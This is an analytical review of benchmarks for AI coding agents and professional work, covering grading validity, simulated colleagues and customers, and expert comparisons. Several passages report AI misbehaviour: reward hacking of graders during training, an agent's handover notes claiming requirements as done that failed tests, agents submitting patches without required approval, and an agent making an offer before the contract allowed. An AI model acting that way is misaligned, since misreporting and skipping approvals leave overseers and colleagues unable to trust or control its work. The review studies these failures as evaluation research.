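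Scoring human pull requests with the same grader would be one way to test the claim. METR needed this comparison to interpret its results, because maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. Lu and colleagues report no scores for human work, so a reader can't tell whether 49% is far below or fairly close to what a good contributor would get.

Human work might well lose points too. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Some of these differences may be because maintainers built tasks from several pull requests or from informal requests. But Cognition also found subtle faults in the merged code, including a security vulnerability that it reported to the maintainers. If FrontierCode would give a zero to code that a project merged, it sets a higher standard than the question "Would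 the maintainer actually merge this PR?" implies, though the higher standard may be a better one.

A more direct test would compare scores with new merge decisions. Maintainers who hadn't written the rubric would review a mixture of passing and failing patches without seeing the scores. If they accepted 80% of the patches that passed and 40% of those that failed, for example, the blockers would help predict merge decisions, but many patches that scored zero would be acceptable. Lu and colleagues report no such comparison. Without one, FrontierCode is best described as a measure of how well patches meet maintainers' written criteria.

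Merge decisions are also flawed. Of 30 merged performance fixes that *Merged, Not Measured* tested, 18 delivered a real improvement on the main workload, while nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) argues that evaluations should also measure whether agents' code stays secure and maintainable after the merge. A careful rubric might predict this better than a busy maintainer's approval does, but that would need to be tested.

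Cognition's commercial interests are another reason to want outside checks. The company sells Devin and also trains coding models, and its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises one that scores within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode at a much lower cost. Silas Alberti, one of the benchmark's authors, also praises a Claude model in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026). None of this shows that the scores are biased, and Cognition published the version 2.0 results even though SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth among the eight models listed. But Epoch AI takes its FrontierCode figures from Cognition's leaderboard, so they are not an independent replication.

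### How well do model judges of code agree with experts?

Model judges do best on narrow questions with clear evidence. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used one to decide whether a reported security flaw matched a known vulnerability. Two doctoral students in security labelled 50 reports without seeing the judge's answers. They agreed with each other every time, and the judge agreed with them on 48. Because the sample was small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to over 99%.

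Agreement was lower when the judge had to decide whether a whole project broke the rules of its task. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build complete programs, the judge matched the majority of the expert reviewers 85.2% of the time. Its kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.71. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 49% agreement. If a judge wrongly failed good work as often as this one disagreed with the experts, about one time in seven, a flawless patch would get past three such blockers only 62% of the time. FrontierCode reduces this risk by using tests for anything that tests can settle.

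Matters of taste are even harder to score automatically. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) compared model judges' choices with those of developers, who in one setting asked for an edit and received two versions of the code. The judges differed significantly from the developers on 6 of 11 established themes in software quality. When assessing edits, for example, they often gave too little weight to clarity. This is a concern for FrontierCode, which uses model judges mainly for such qualities. But the maintainers' written criteria should help, because a criterion such as "every line of a warning must go through LOG_WARNING()" leaves much less room for a judge's biases than "is this good code?"

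Averages can also hide where a judge fails. If human raters agree on the easy cases and split on the hard ones, a judge could score well overall from the easy cases alone. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) therefore sorts the items from three earlier studies of model judges (on code summaries, descriptions of changes, and readability) by how far the human raters agreed. The same breakdown would be useful for merge decisions, where reviewers often disagree.

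FrontierCode's first version took more than 6,000 hours of skilled work, at 40 hours per task, so it is tempting to have a model write the rubrics too. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a model explores the repository and writes weighted criteria. The judge sees only the task, the patch and the rubric, so the rubric must include everything the judge needs to know about the project. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), the model-written rubrics are final before the reference solution gets a quality score, and the model may not treat the reference as a guide to the project's conventions. These precautions are sensible because the rubric might otherwise reward patches just for resembling the reference. Both methods save a lot of labour, but they also remove the expert whose judgement the score was supposed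 to contain, so it is even more important to compare the scores with real reviewers' judgements later.

### What if models are trained to please the judge?

An automatic judge that agrees with experts on ordinary patches may stop agreeing with them once developers train models to score well on it. Training rewards whatever raises the score, so if the judge tends to approve of code with confident comments, a model can learn to write them without improving the code. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that models may have had chances to learn reward hacking during training, so scoring functions have to resist gaming as well as capture what the evaluator wants.

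There is little direct evidence on how this applies to judges of code quality, but Cognition's account of training SWE-2 offers a hint. Cognition used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Each attempt earned 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus a penalty for cost. During training, Cognition repeatedly used earlier versions of SWE-2 to make its graders harder to cheat, which suggests that the model would have learned to cheat graders that were left unchanged. These graders may have been mostly tests, and a model judge can probably be cheated in more ways.

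The FrontierCode scores give some idea of whether the training produced real skill. SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 points on version 2.0, which came out seven weeks after SWE-2. If SWE-2 had mainly learned the quirks of the older version, its lead should have shrunk on the new one. However, Cognition built both versions by largely the same method, so a habit that earns points from its graders but that maintainers don't value could also have carried over.

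## What is lost when a task is made self-contained?

FrontierCode's grader comes closer to a maintainer's judgement than tests alone do, but the agent works under much the same conditions as in SWE-bench. The agent gets one request, works alone and is finished when it submits. The prompts are short, but the repository contains everything else the agent needs. In most jobs, the work includes getting a task to the point where a short request and the material at hand are enough.

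Suppose the manager of an online shop asks a programmer to let customers cancel their orders. The programmer has to ask whether that includes shipped orders. All refunds go through one module, though nobody has written that down, and only the accountant knows that refunds above a certain amount need approval. The website promises customers 30 days to cancel, while the contract with the supplier allows 14, so somebody has to decide which applies. A week after release, the manager notices that customers who paid with vouchers get nothing back, and wants that changed. If the programmer makes a mistake, the shop might refund some customers twice.

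To turn this job into a self-contained benchmark item, a designer would settle the open questions, write the answers into the task description and add tests. This reduces the job to programming to a specification. It makes the grading fair and the runs comparable, but it removes the questions, the conflict, the follow-up request and the risk. Follow-up work alone can reveal problems that a benchmark ending with the first submission can't detect. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents work on the same program over many rounds, and quality problems accumulate.

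### What a company's own code adds

A codebase can make a job hard even when the request is clear. Nobody can read all of a large one, so a programmer may write something the project already has, as METR's agent did when it wrote new code to count characters for stdlib-js. In an old codebase, behaviour that looks like a bug may be deliberate, as the .NET engineer discovered from the tests that Copilot had changed. If the code is private, a model probably hasn't seen it in training. It may work well with Django, but it has to work out a company's billing rules and coding habits from scratch.

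Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on private code that the company licensed from other businesses. In one task, a billing service is issuing every invoice without tax. Some businesses that use it set their own tax rate, some need an outside tax service to price each invoice, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt whatever the business does. If the tax service rejects an address, the agent's code has to report the problem but still issue the invoice.

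Eight combinations of a model and a coding tool attempted each task eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code did best, at 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex at 33.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%.

There are only ten tasks, so these scores are very imprecise. The standard error for the top score is somewhere between about 5 points, if all 80 runs were independent, and about 15, if the model always passed some tasks and always failed the others. Fable 5.1's 5-point lead over Astra is therefore little evidence of a real difference. It is also unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the code being private without a comparison to equally demanding tasks on public code. Specific Labs, which licenses private code, has a commercial interest in the answer.

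Real-SWE also leaves out most of what the shop's programmer had to do. Specific Labs describes its prompts as only "slightly underspecified" and requires that an agent be able to read or discover everything the grader checks. The agent cannot ask anyone about what the prompt leaves out.

### A simulated software company

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, each with their own responsibilities and limited knowledge. Its 101 development assignments each use a different real repository. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, explains that the agent starts with a handover text of about 200 words. It has to find the remaining requirements by searching documents, chat histories and old change requests, and by asking colleagues. On average, six colleagues know something essential. Some of the information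 conflicts. The agent has eight hours to work out the requirements, write and test the code, and write a handover note.

These are big assignments. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average, whereas the human fix for the Astropy issue changed two lines. Hidden tests check the result, and an assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. Cornelißen gives these results for the three best of the eleven models:

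| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

Lei et al. traced individual requirements through the runs of Opus 5.5. On average, 93% of its first questions about a piece of work went to the colleague responsible for it, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that colleagues sometimes asked it to wait, and in 153 of 450 such cases it never returned to the question. Some other models hardly asked at all. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent no messages and obtained about 2% of the information its colleagues held.

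Opus 5.5 also failed to implement requirements that it did know about. These account for 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could match to a requirement. In its handover notes, it reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them failed their tests. A false report like this doesn't lower a SWE-bench score beyond the failed item itself, but in a company, a colleague might read the note and build on a feature that doesn't work.

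### Why so few assignments count as complete

All-or-nothing scoring, as with FrontierCode's blockers, produces low totals by itself. A 90% chance of clearing each of ten blockers leaves only a 35% chance of clearing them all, and a 63% chance of clearing each would leave a 1% chance.

A benchmark published by the payments company Stripe in November 2026 shows the same effect. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents scored 78.1% on average, but only 29.4% of runs passed every check. If each run had five independent checks, each with a 78.1% chance of passing, about 29% of runs would pass all five (0.781⁵ ≈ 0.29).

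A similar estimate works for Opus 5.5 in SWE-CoWork. Its reports listed about eight requirements per assignment as done, and 69% of those passed. If the passes were independent, all eight would pass about 5% of the time, which is close to the 7% of assignments it completed. The estimate is rough because requirements in the same assignment tend to pass or fail together and Opus's reports left some out. But it suggests that the two headline figures, 63% and under 8%, are compatible without any special failure in the final part of the work.

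Lei and colleagues also tested the effect of missing context by giving Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. The share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points for each, but neither completed any more assignments. Having to find the requirements accounted for about two-fifths of the tests Astra failed, but it can't be the main reason that 93 of Astra's 101 assignments were incomplete. The size of the assignments and the strict scoring are better explanations, so the completion rate of "under 8%" shouldn't be attributed mainly to the difficulty of working with colleagues.

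The two ways of scoring also suit different purposes. If the shop's cancellation feature handles everything correctly except vouchers, a programmer can finish it in an hour, and a score of zero badly understates its value. If the feature's only fault is that it refunds people twice, the shop can't use it. The share of tests passed better indicates how much an agent would help someone who checks and finishes its work, while the completion rate is more relevant to someone who wants to hand over the whole job.

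### Asking the client first

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler situation, in which one client knows all the requirements. Its 100 tasks are based on freelance jobs on Upwork that each paid at least $4,000 for new software. The agent receives an incomplete request and can question the client, played by another model, until it is ready to start. After that it gets no more help.

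Two separate runs of the same model then receive the conversation. In one, the agent writes the software, which must pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund, and a model judge compares its answers with reference answers. Li and colleagues kept the runs separate because a question about refunds could remind the agent of a requirement it had overlooked.

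GPT-6 Astra did best on both measures, scoring 87.5% on the questions and delivering working software for 67 of the 100 tasks. Across nine models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.89. This may be because stronger models are better at both, rather than because better clarification leads to better software. The experiment with complete requirements in *SWE-CoWork* is better evidence on this point because it changed only the information, and it found a clear but limited benefit.

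Astra may also have had an advantage because Li and colleagues used it to extract the requirements from recorded conversations between clients and freelancers. If a conversation was ambiguous, the tests may reflect Astra's interpretation, although two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks for consistency.

In the recorded conversations where clients revealed requirements after the initial request, an average of 69% of those requirements came in the first quarter of the conversation. Questions at the start could therefore bring out most of the missing requirements. But SWE-Clar leaves out the later part of the conversation, where freelancers still learned a good deal, perhaps because clients often don't know what they want until they see a first version.

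### Decisions that belong to someone else

The shop's programmer also needed the accountant's approval, which is different from needing information. To study this, Wang, Yuan and Jiang (2026) turned SWE-bench issues into 250 team tasks in *SWE-Team-Bench*. Four or five agents each act for a different person, with private notes and limited powers. One agent can edit the code, another has to approve the change, and a third runs the tests and submits the patch.

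Following the process did little to ensure a correct patch. When a team of recent models completed every required step, its patch still failed SWE-bench's tests 63% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. The best team of recent models resolved 35.2% of the issues. These figures can't be compared directly with ordinary SWE-bench scores. Although the benchmark adds colleagues back to the task, it keeps costs down by replacing each repository with a small extract, typically four files and 116 lines, built around the code that the human fix changed.

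In some runs, an agent whose approval was necessary couldn't read the records it needed to check the change. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 waited for approval until they ran out of turns, while teams of GPT-6.1 Sol usually submitted the patch without approval. Which is worse depends on the consequences. It is silly to hold up a spelling correction indefinitely, but for a change to password handling, a delay is much better than an unapproved release.

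*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this kind of judgement and keeps the technical work easy. The agent spends a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations, with email, chat and a calendar, while other models play its coworkers. The 100 tasks have 566 checks in total on what the agent must or must not do, and a run passes only if it passes every check for its task.

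In one task, the agent schedules programmes for a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent has to update the listings, tell the right people and deal with an advertiser whose slot has disappeared. Under the advertiser's contract, which is in the agent's files, the agent may not offer a new slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra followed this rule in one of three runs. In the other two it offered a slot too early, and in one of those it tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read the email.

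Astra, the best of the eleven models, passed 68.2% of single runs. It solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 50.0% all three times. Consistency matters when actions have consequences, because a company can't rerun the day and keep the best version. On average, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of those that depended on the agent's relationship to other people. Within that second group, they passed 61.3% of the checks that called for discretion or fairness. Giving the models more time to reason reduced failures to take required actions by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%.

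Barres and colleagues also had professionals do the same work, which makes the low scores easier to interpret. Professionals working alone passed only 6.2% of their workdays. The comparison isn't fair, because they were new to the company and worked against a clock that ran eight times faster than real time, but it shows that a low all-or-nothing score doesn't prove an agent is worse than a person. The average agent scored far higher than the professionals on technical checks and about the same on discretion.

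The pass rates shouldn't be taken as success rates for office work in general, because Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, which left out the easiest ones. Some of the checks are also disputable. Five models each judged the two failed television runs three times without seeing the checks, and every time they said that the agent had handled the day well. In 19 of these 30 judgements the model described the early offer and approved of it, and in one it explained that the agent had the authority to schedule the slot. The contract makes that answer wrong, but an employee at another station might well have had that authority.

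### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

SWE-CoWork, SWE-Clar and CoworkerBench all use language models to play the people around the agent. This adds a threat to validity, since an agent may do well or badly because the simulated people behave in ways that real people wouldn't.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examines τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. In one experiment, the researchers kept the agent the same and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. On a leaderboard, a gap of that size would look like a real difference in ability between two agents.

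They then chose 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and had people play the customers. They set the levels by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer, so its average success rate with that customer was 50% by design. With participants from the United States, it was 45.2%. The gap was much larger at some levels. With real people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved 60% of the time.

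Part of the first error would have appeared even with a perfect simulation. Each task had only five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were bound to have higher success rates when run again. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to attribute to chance, although with three tasks at each level, one unusual task could have a large effect.

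The results also depended on who the customer was. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was nearly 19 points. No single simulated customer can represent both groups, so the agent's score with such a customer will be wrong for at least one of them.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulators on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated customers tended to give all their information at once and to stay cooperative when the agent made mistakes. This created an "easy mode" in which agents succeeded more often than with people. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. But the people in both studies were volunteers or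 paid participants acting out instructions. Real customers, with their own money at stake, might differ from the simulations even more.

A simulation can also make the work harder than it really is. In CoworkerBench, a coworker acts only when the agent contacts them or the script calls for it. A real sales manager who saw the email to the advertiser might have phoned straight away. And if an agent in a real office forgets a question, the colleague may remember it and answer anyway.

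Benchmark designers have controlled some of these problems. In SWE-Clar, a second model checks each of the client's replies for accuracy and completeness before the agent sees it. This prevents an agent from failing because the client gave a wrong answer, but it also makes the client more dependable than many real ones. Barres and colleagues had three different models play the coworkers on 30 tasks and found no significant change in any agent's score. This suggests that the choice of model matters little, but all three might be more patient than people are. Caban (2026) makes the general point in *Measurement Without Validity* that agreement about a distorted simulation doesn't make it accurate.

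Caban also argues that errors in the tasks, the simulated people and the grading compound. If these stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid information, only 42% is left. This is a useful warning against judging each stage separately, but the 42% shouldn't be taken literally, because nobody can measure these percentages for a whole benchmark and errors at different stages can cancel, as false positives and false negatives can.

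Recordings of real work may make simulated users more lifelike. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, used 89 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They couldn't simply resend the developers' messages to a new agent, because a complaint about an early commit makes no sense to an agent that hasn't committed anything. Their simulator keeps a list of what the developer wanted and what prompted each request, and raises a request only when it fits the new agent's behaviour. Its replies were closer to the real ones than those of three other simulators, but still scored only 53 out of 100 for similarity. In about half of the replays, it also asked for work that the developer had never requested. When they used it to compare five models, the winner depended on how the developers had revealed their requirements, for example whether they gave the details at the start, so choosing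 one kind of user can change the ranking as well as the scores.

### When is it fair to withhold information?

One can object that withholding information from the agent makes benchmarks worse. An agent that doesn't know whether to allow 14 or 30 days for cancellations can only guess, so a test that accepts only one answer measures luck. If hidden requirements were faults in SWE-bench Verified, it would be odd to call them realistic when a simulated colleague holds the missing fact.

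As with FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria, what matters is whether the agent had a reasonable way to find out what was expected. In SWE-CoWork, it can ask the responsible colleague. CoworkerBench formally requires each check to cite where in the simulated world the agent could have learned what was expected. Failing to ask is a real weakness if a benchmark follows such a rule, but otherwise a low score may show only that the designer left something out.

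Many real tasks are well specified. Some bug reports include the exact steps and the expected result, and a company that uses agents heavily has good reason to write its requests this way. Microsoft's .NET team got much better results after preparing its instructions and choosing suitable tasks. For such work, a self-contained benchmark may be closer to actual use than a simulated office with 26 colleagues. But someone has to write the specification. In the shop, that person would have to talk to the accountant, settle the conflict over the 30 days and think of the vouchers, and a benchmark score doesn't include the hours this takes.

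## Does the same gap appear in professional work outside software?

Most professions have nothing like software's test suites, so someone has to judge the finished work. A program can't check, for example, whether a floor plan suits the family that will live there. METR could measure a gap in software because each patch got two verdicts, one from the tests and one from a maintainer. In other fields, the automatic score usually comes from a model judge or from exam questions with stored answers.

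### GDPval: which product would a professional prefer?

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built *GDPval*, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. Each task includes a request, the professional's own finished work and, often, reference files.

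In one task, the technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page plan of the stage. The request describes what each of the five musicians plays and needs to hear, down to the angle of the drummer's loudspeaker. A program could check that the plan is one page long, but not whether a crew at an unfamiliar venue could set up the stage from it.

OpenAI had other professionals from the same occupation compare the unlabeled human and AI products and say which was better. The comparison was not perfectly blind, since Grok's work occasionally included the model's name. OpenAI used 220 of the tasks, with three attempts per model and three graders per attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons for each model, and each took over an hour on average.

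The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred the AI product, and evaluators often add the ties. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

A product that loses to a human's can still be usable, so a win rate does not measure the share of usable products. When OpenAI showed other experts a sample of GPT-5's losing products, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23%, the experts judged the AI product better than the human's, and in the remaining ratings, about half of the total, they judged it acceptable but weaker.

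Nor does a win rate show how much time a model saves, because someone has to check the work. The professionals needed 404 minutes per task on average, and GPT-5 was 90 times as fast. But checking its product took an expert 109 minutes. If the expert then redid the 61% of tasks on which GPT-5 didn't win, the average would be

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is a saving of only 11%. This estimate undervalues GPT-5 by treating acceptable but weaker products as worthless. However, it also leaves out the harm from rare catastrophic mistakes that the expert fails to notice.

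### The same tasks with model judges

Because expert grading is expensive, many recent GDPval results come from GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis. It gives models the 220 public tasks, a command line and a web browser. A panel of model judges then compares the models' work in pairs (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that this makes GDPval a very different kind of test.

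GDPval-AA compares AI products only with each other and turns the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. These are the leading scores on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*:

| Model | Rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 | ±23 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | ±27 |

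If the ratings use the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, Opus 5.5's 10-point lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro means that the judges prefer its work about 51% of the time, so the top three are effectively tied. The ratings also don't show whether any of these models matches a professional, because the ratings could stay the same if every model became equally more likely to beat the human product.

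Ratings from different versions of the test aren't comparable either. Claude Opus 5 has a rating of 1730 on version 2.1, but *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1861 on version 2.

Patwardhan and colleagues built a grader on GPT-5 and tested how well it could replace human experts. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Opposite verdicts counted as no agreement, and a tie against a win or a loss counted as half, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The GPT-5 grader's margin above 50% was about three-quarters of the experts' margin.

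An average agreement of 65.7% is fairly good, but it can hide a bias towards particular models. OpenAI's grader agreed less well with the experts about the stronger OpenAI models, and other research has found that models often favour their own output. A small bias of this kind would barely change the average, but it could easily reorder models that are 10 points apart. Artificial Analysis's panel may reduce the problem, but OpenAI's agreement figures don't directly measure how well that panel performs.

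### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept the work?

For *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025), researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI bought completed projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, and kept 240. Each project consists of the client's brief, any input files and the freelancer's product. One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone. The projects had taken a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5, and their median cost was $200.

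The AI system gets the brief and the files and submits its product. Three trained evaluators compare it with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet the listed criteria and still look unprofessional.

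The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost every product in the first round was a failure. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The researchers also rechecked all the products marked as successes, which is better evidence.

In October 2025, the best system, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. The rate was 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. Many products failed for basic reasons. Evaluators found 35.7% incomplete and 17.6% corrupted or otherwise unusable. Failures included a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

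The latest results are from July 2026, when the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a rate of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* now give 15.8%. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. With 240 projects, the 95% interval for Fable 5 is about 11% to 20%, so the improvement since 2025 is too large to be due to chance.

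Not all of it is due to better models, however. The first systems had one hour and $30 per project. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, professional software, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it accepted one or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150, three times that of the other newer systems, because it costs more to run. Brand and Burnham note that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements to the setup, which suggests that more time and software alone were not enough.

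### A model judge that accepted too much

The Center for AI Safety also built a model judge that opens both products in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its threshold until its acceptance rate on four older systems matched the human rate of 3.3%. Then they applied it to newer models:

| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the model judge |
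|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

This result is the closest counterpart to METR's finding about code, since a program and people scored the same work and the program's scores were far higher. The program still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

Calibrating the judge on older systems didn't keep it accurate on GPT-5.5. It must have accepted at least 12% of the GPT-5.5 work that human evaluators rejected, even if it also accepted everything they accepted. For the older systems, that false-positive rate can't have been more than about 3%. This is probably because the faults in newer models' work are harder to see. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To notice this, the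 judge would have had to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, and current agents are bad at operating such software.

### Why is one score 74% and the other 4%?

In February 2026, the top scores were 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of GDPval comparisons at its highest reasoning setting, but completed only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects at medium effort.

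| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Professionals wrote them, based on their work | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual products | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, video, audio, 3D models |
| Question for the judges | Which product is better? | Would a client accept this as the commissioned work? |

The freelance projects are four times as long, but length alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The evidence is mixed, and there are still few successes to analyse. In GDPval, models won less often on longer tasks. In the Remote Labor Index, their success rate didn't fall as human time rose, and if anything rose slightly. The models failed at some work that specialists do quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding and digital art projects in minutes. The Center for AI Safety concludes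 that time horizons, METR's measure of ability, don't suit this mixture of work.

File types look like a better explanation. Models are much better at text than at video or 3D design, and the early successes in the Remote Labor Index included report writing, simple audio editing and code for interactive charts. The selection of projects adds to the difference. The Remote Labor Index included only projects whose products evaluators could inspect in a web browser, which excluded work such as back-end programming that models might have done well. The agents also worked on Linux, so they had to use free alternatives to Photoshop.

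The two questions also measure different things, because an AI product can beat a poor human one and still be unacceptable, or lose to an excellent one and still be usable. GPT-5 seems to have often lost with usable work. It won 39% of its comparisons, and if experts' ratings of the sampled losses are typical, about 71% of the remaining products were acceptable or better. If all the winners were usable too, about 82% of its products were usable, about twice the win rate. Asking about acceptability would therefore probably have raised GPT-5's GDPval score, so the change of question can't by itself explain why the freelance scores are so low. Having the same judges answer both questions about the same products would test this directly.

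Both benchmarks give the model everything it needs at the start and leave out any discussion with the client, so neither percentage is the share of professional work that AI can do. When OpenAI cut its requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

### When the product is advice

When professional work ends with a person making a decision, even a correct answer from a model may not help. A randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, shows how large the gap can be. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers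 in advance.

Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the descriptions directly to the models.

When tested alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. People using any of these models identified a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and the right action in at most 44.2%. The control group, who used their usual methods, did better than the people using models at identifying a relevant condition (47.0%) and about as well at choosing an action.

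Participants sometimes left out details the model needed. One described stomach pains after a takeaway but not where the pain was. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant accepted this, although the case was gallstones. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answers.

Neither of the two tests without human participants would have revealed this. The models did far better on medical exam questions about the same conditions than people did with the models' help. When the researchers replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. This is closer to the human result than the 94.9% the models achieved on their own, but still far too high, as with the simulated customers in τ-bench.

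The trial is limited because its participants acted out ten written cases instead of describing their own illnesses, and all three models date from 2024. A newer model might ask where the pain is before answering, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that it does. Finding out would require repeating the trial with people.

### Should evaluators measure people instead of products?

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue that results like these call for a different kind of evaluation. They collect 28 examples from education, software, healthcare and law where they say a system did well on a benchmark but failed in practice. In one, a hospital system for detecting sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) missed 67% of cases despite good results in the developer's own tests.

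They describe three ways in which a score can mislead. It may measure something convenient in place of what matters, capture performance with AI at one moment while ignoring what people retain, or average away the failures of particular groups. Their alternative is to measure utility, the change in what a person can do:

U = C(after) − C(before)

C is a list of measurements, such as decision quality, for a particular person, goal and setting. The "before" value can be the person's earlier ability or what they can do now without the system.

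The medical trial fits this definition well if its control group is used as the comparison. Utility was then about −12 percentage points or worse for naming a condition and roughly zero for choosing an action. No exam score could have shown the negative result. The trial also supports Mondal and Bhardwaj's first complaint, that medical knowledge is a poor proxy for useful advice. It doesn't test their second, because the participants weren't examined again weeks later without a model.

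The 28 cases are weaker evidence for the claim that the gap is "systematic". Mondal and Bhardwaj present only failures, so the collection can't show how often benchmarks predict practical results correctly. Many of the cases also don't involve generative AI. The sepsis system was a statistical predictor, and other cases concern a score for the risk of reoffending and false alarms from heart monitors. These cases show that misleading measures are an old problem, but not how misleading today's language model benchmarks are.

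The proposal also goes too far in basing all evaluation on the change in human ability. A client who commissions an animated advertisement wants a good advertisement and doesn't need to become a better animator. The outcome that matters to that client is the quality of the product, which the Remote Labor Index measures fairly directly. Utility is the better measure when a person has to learn something, make a decision or take responsibility for the result.

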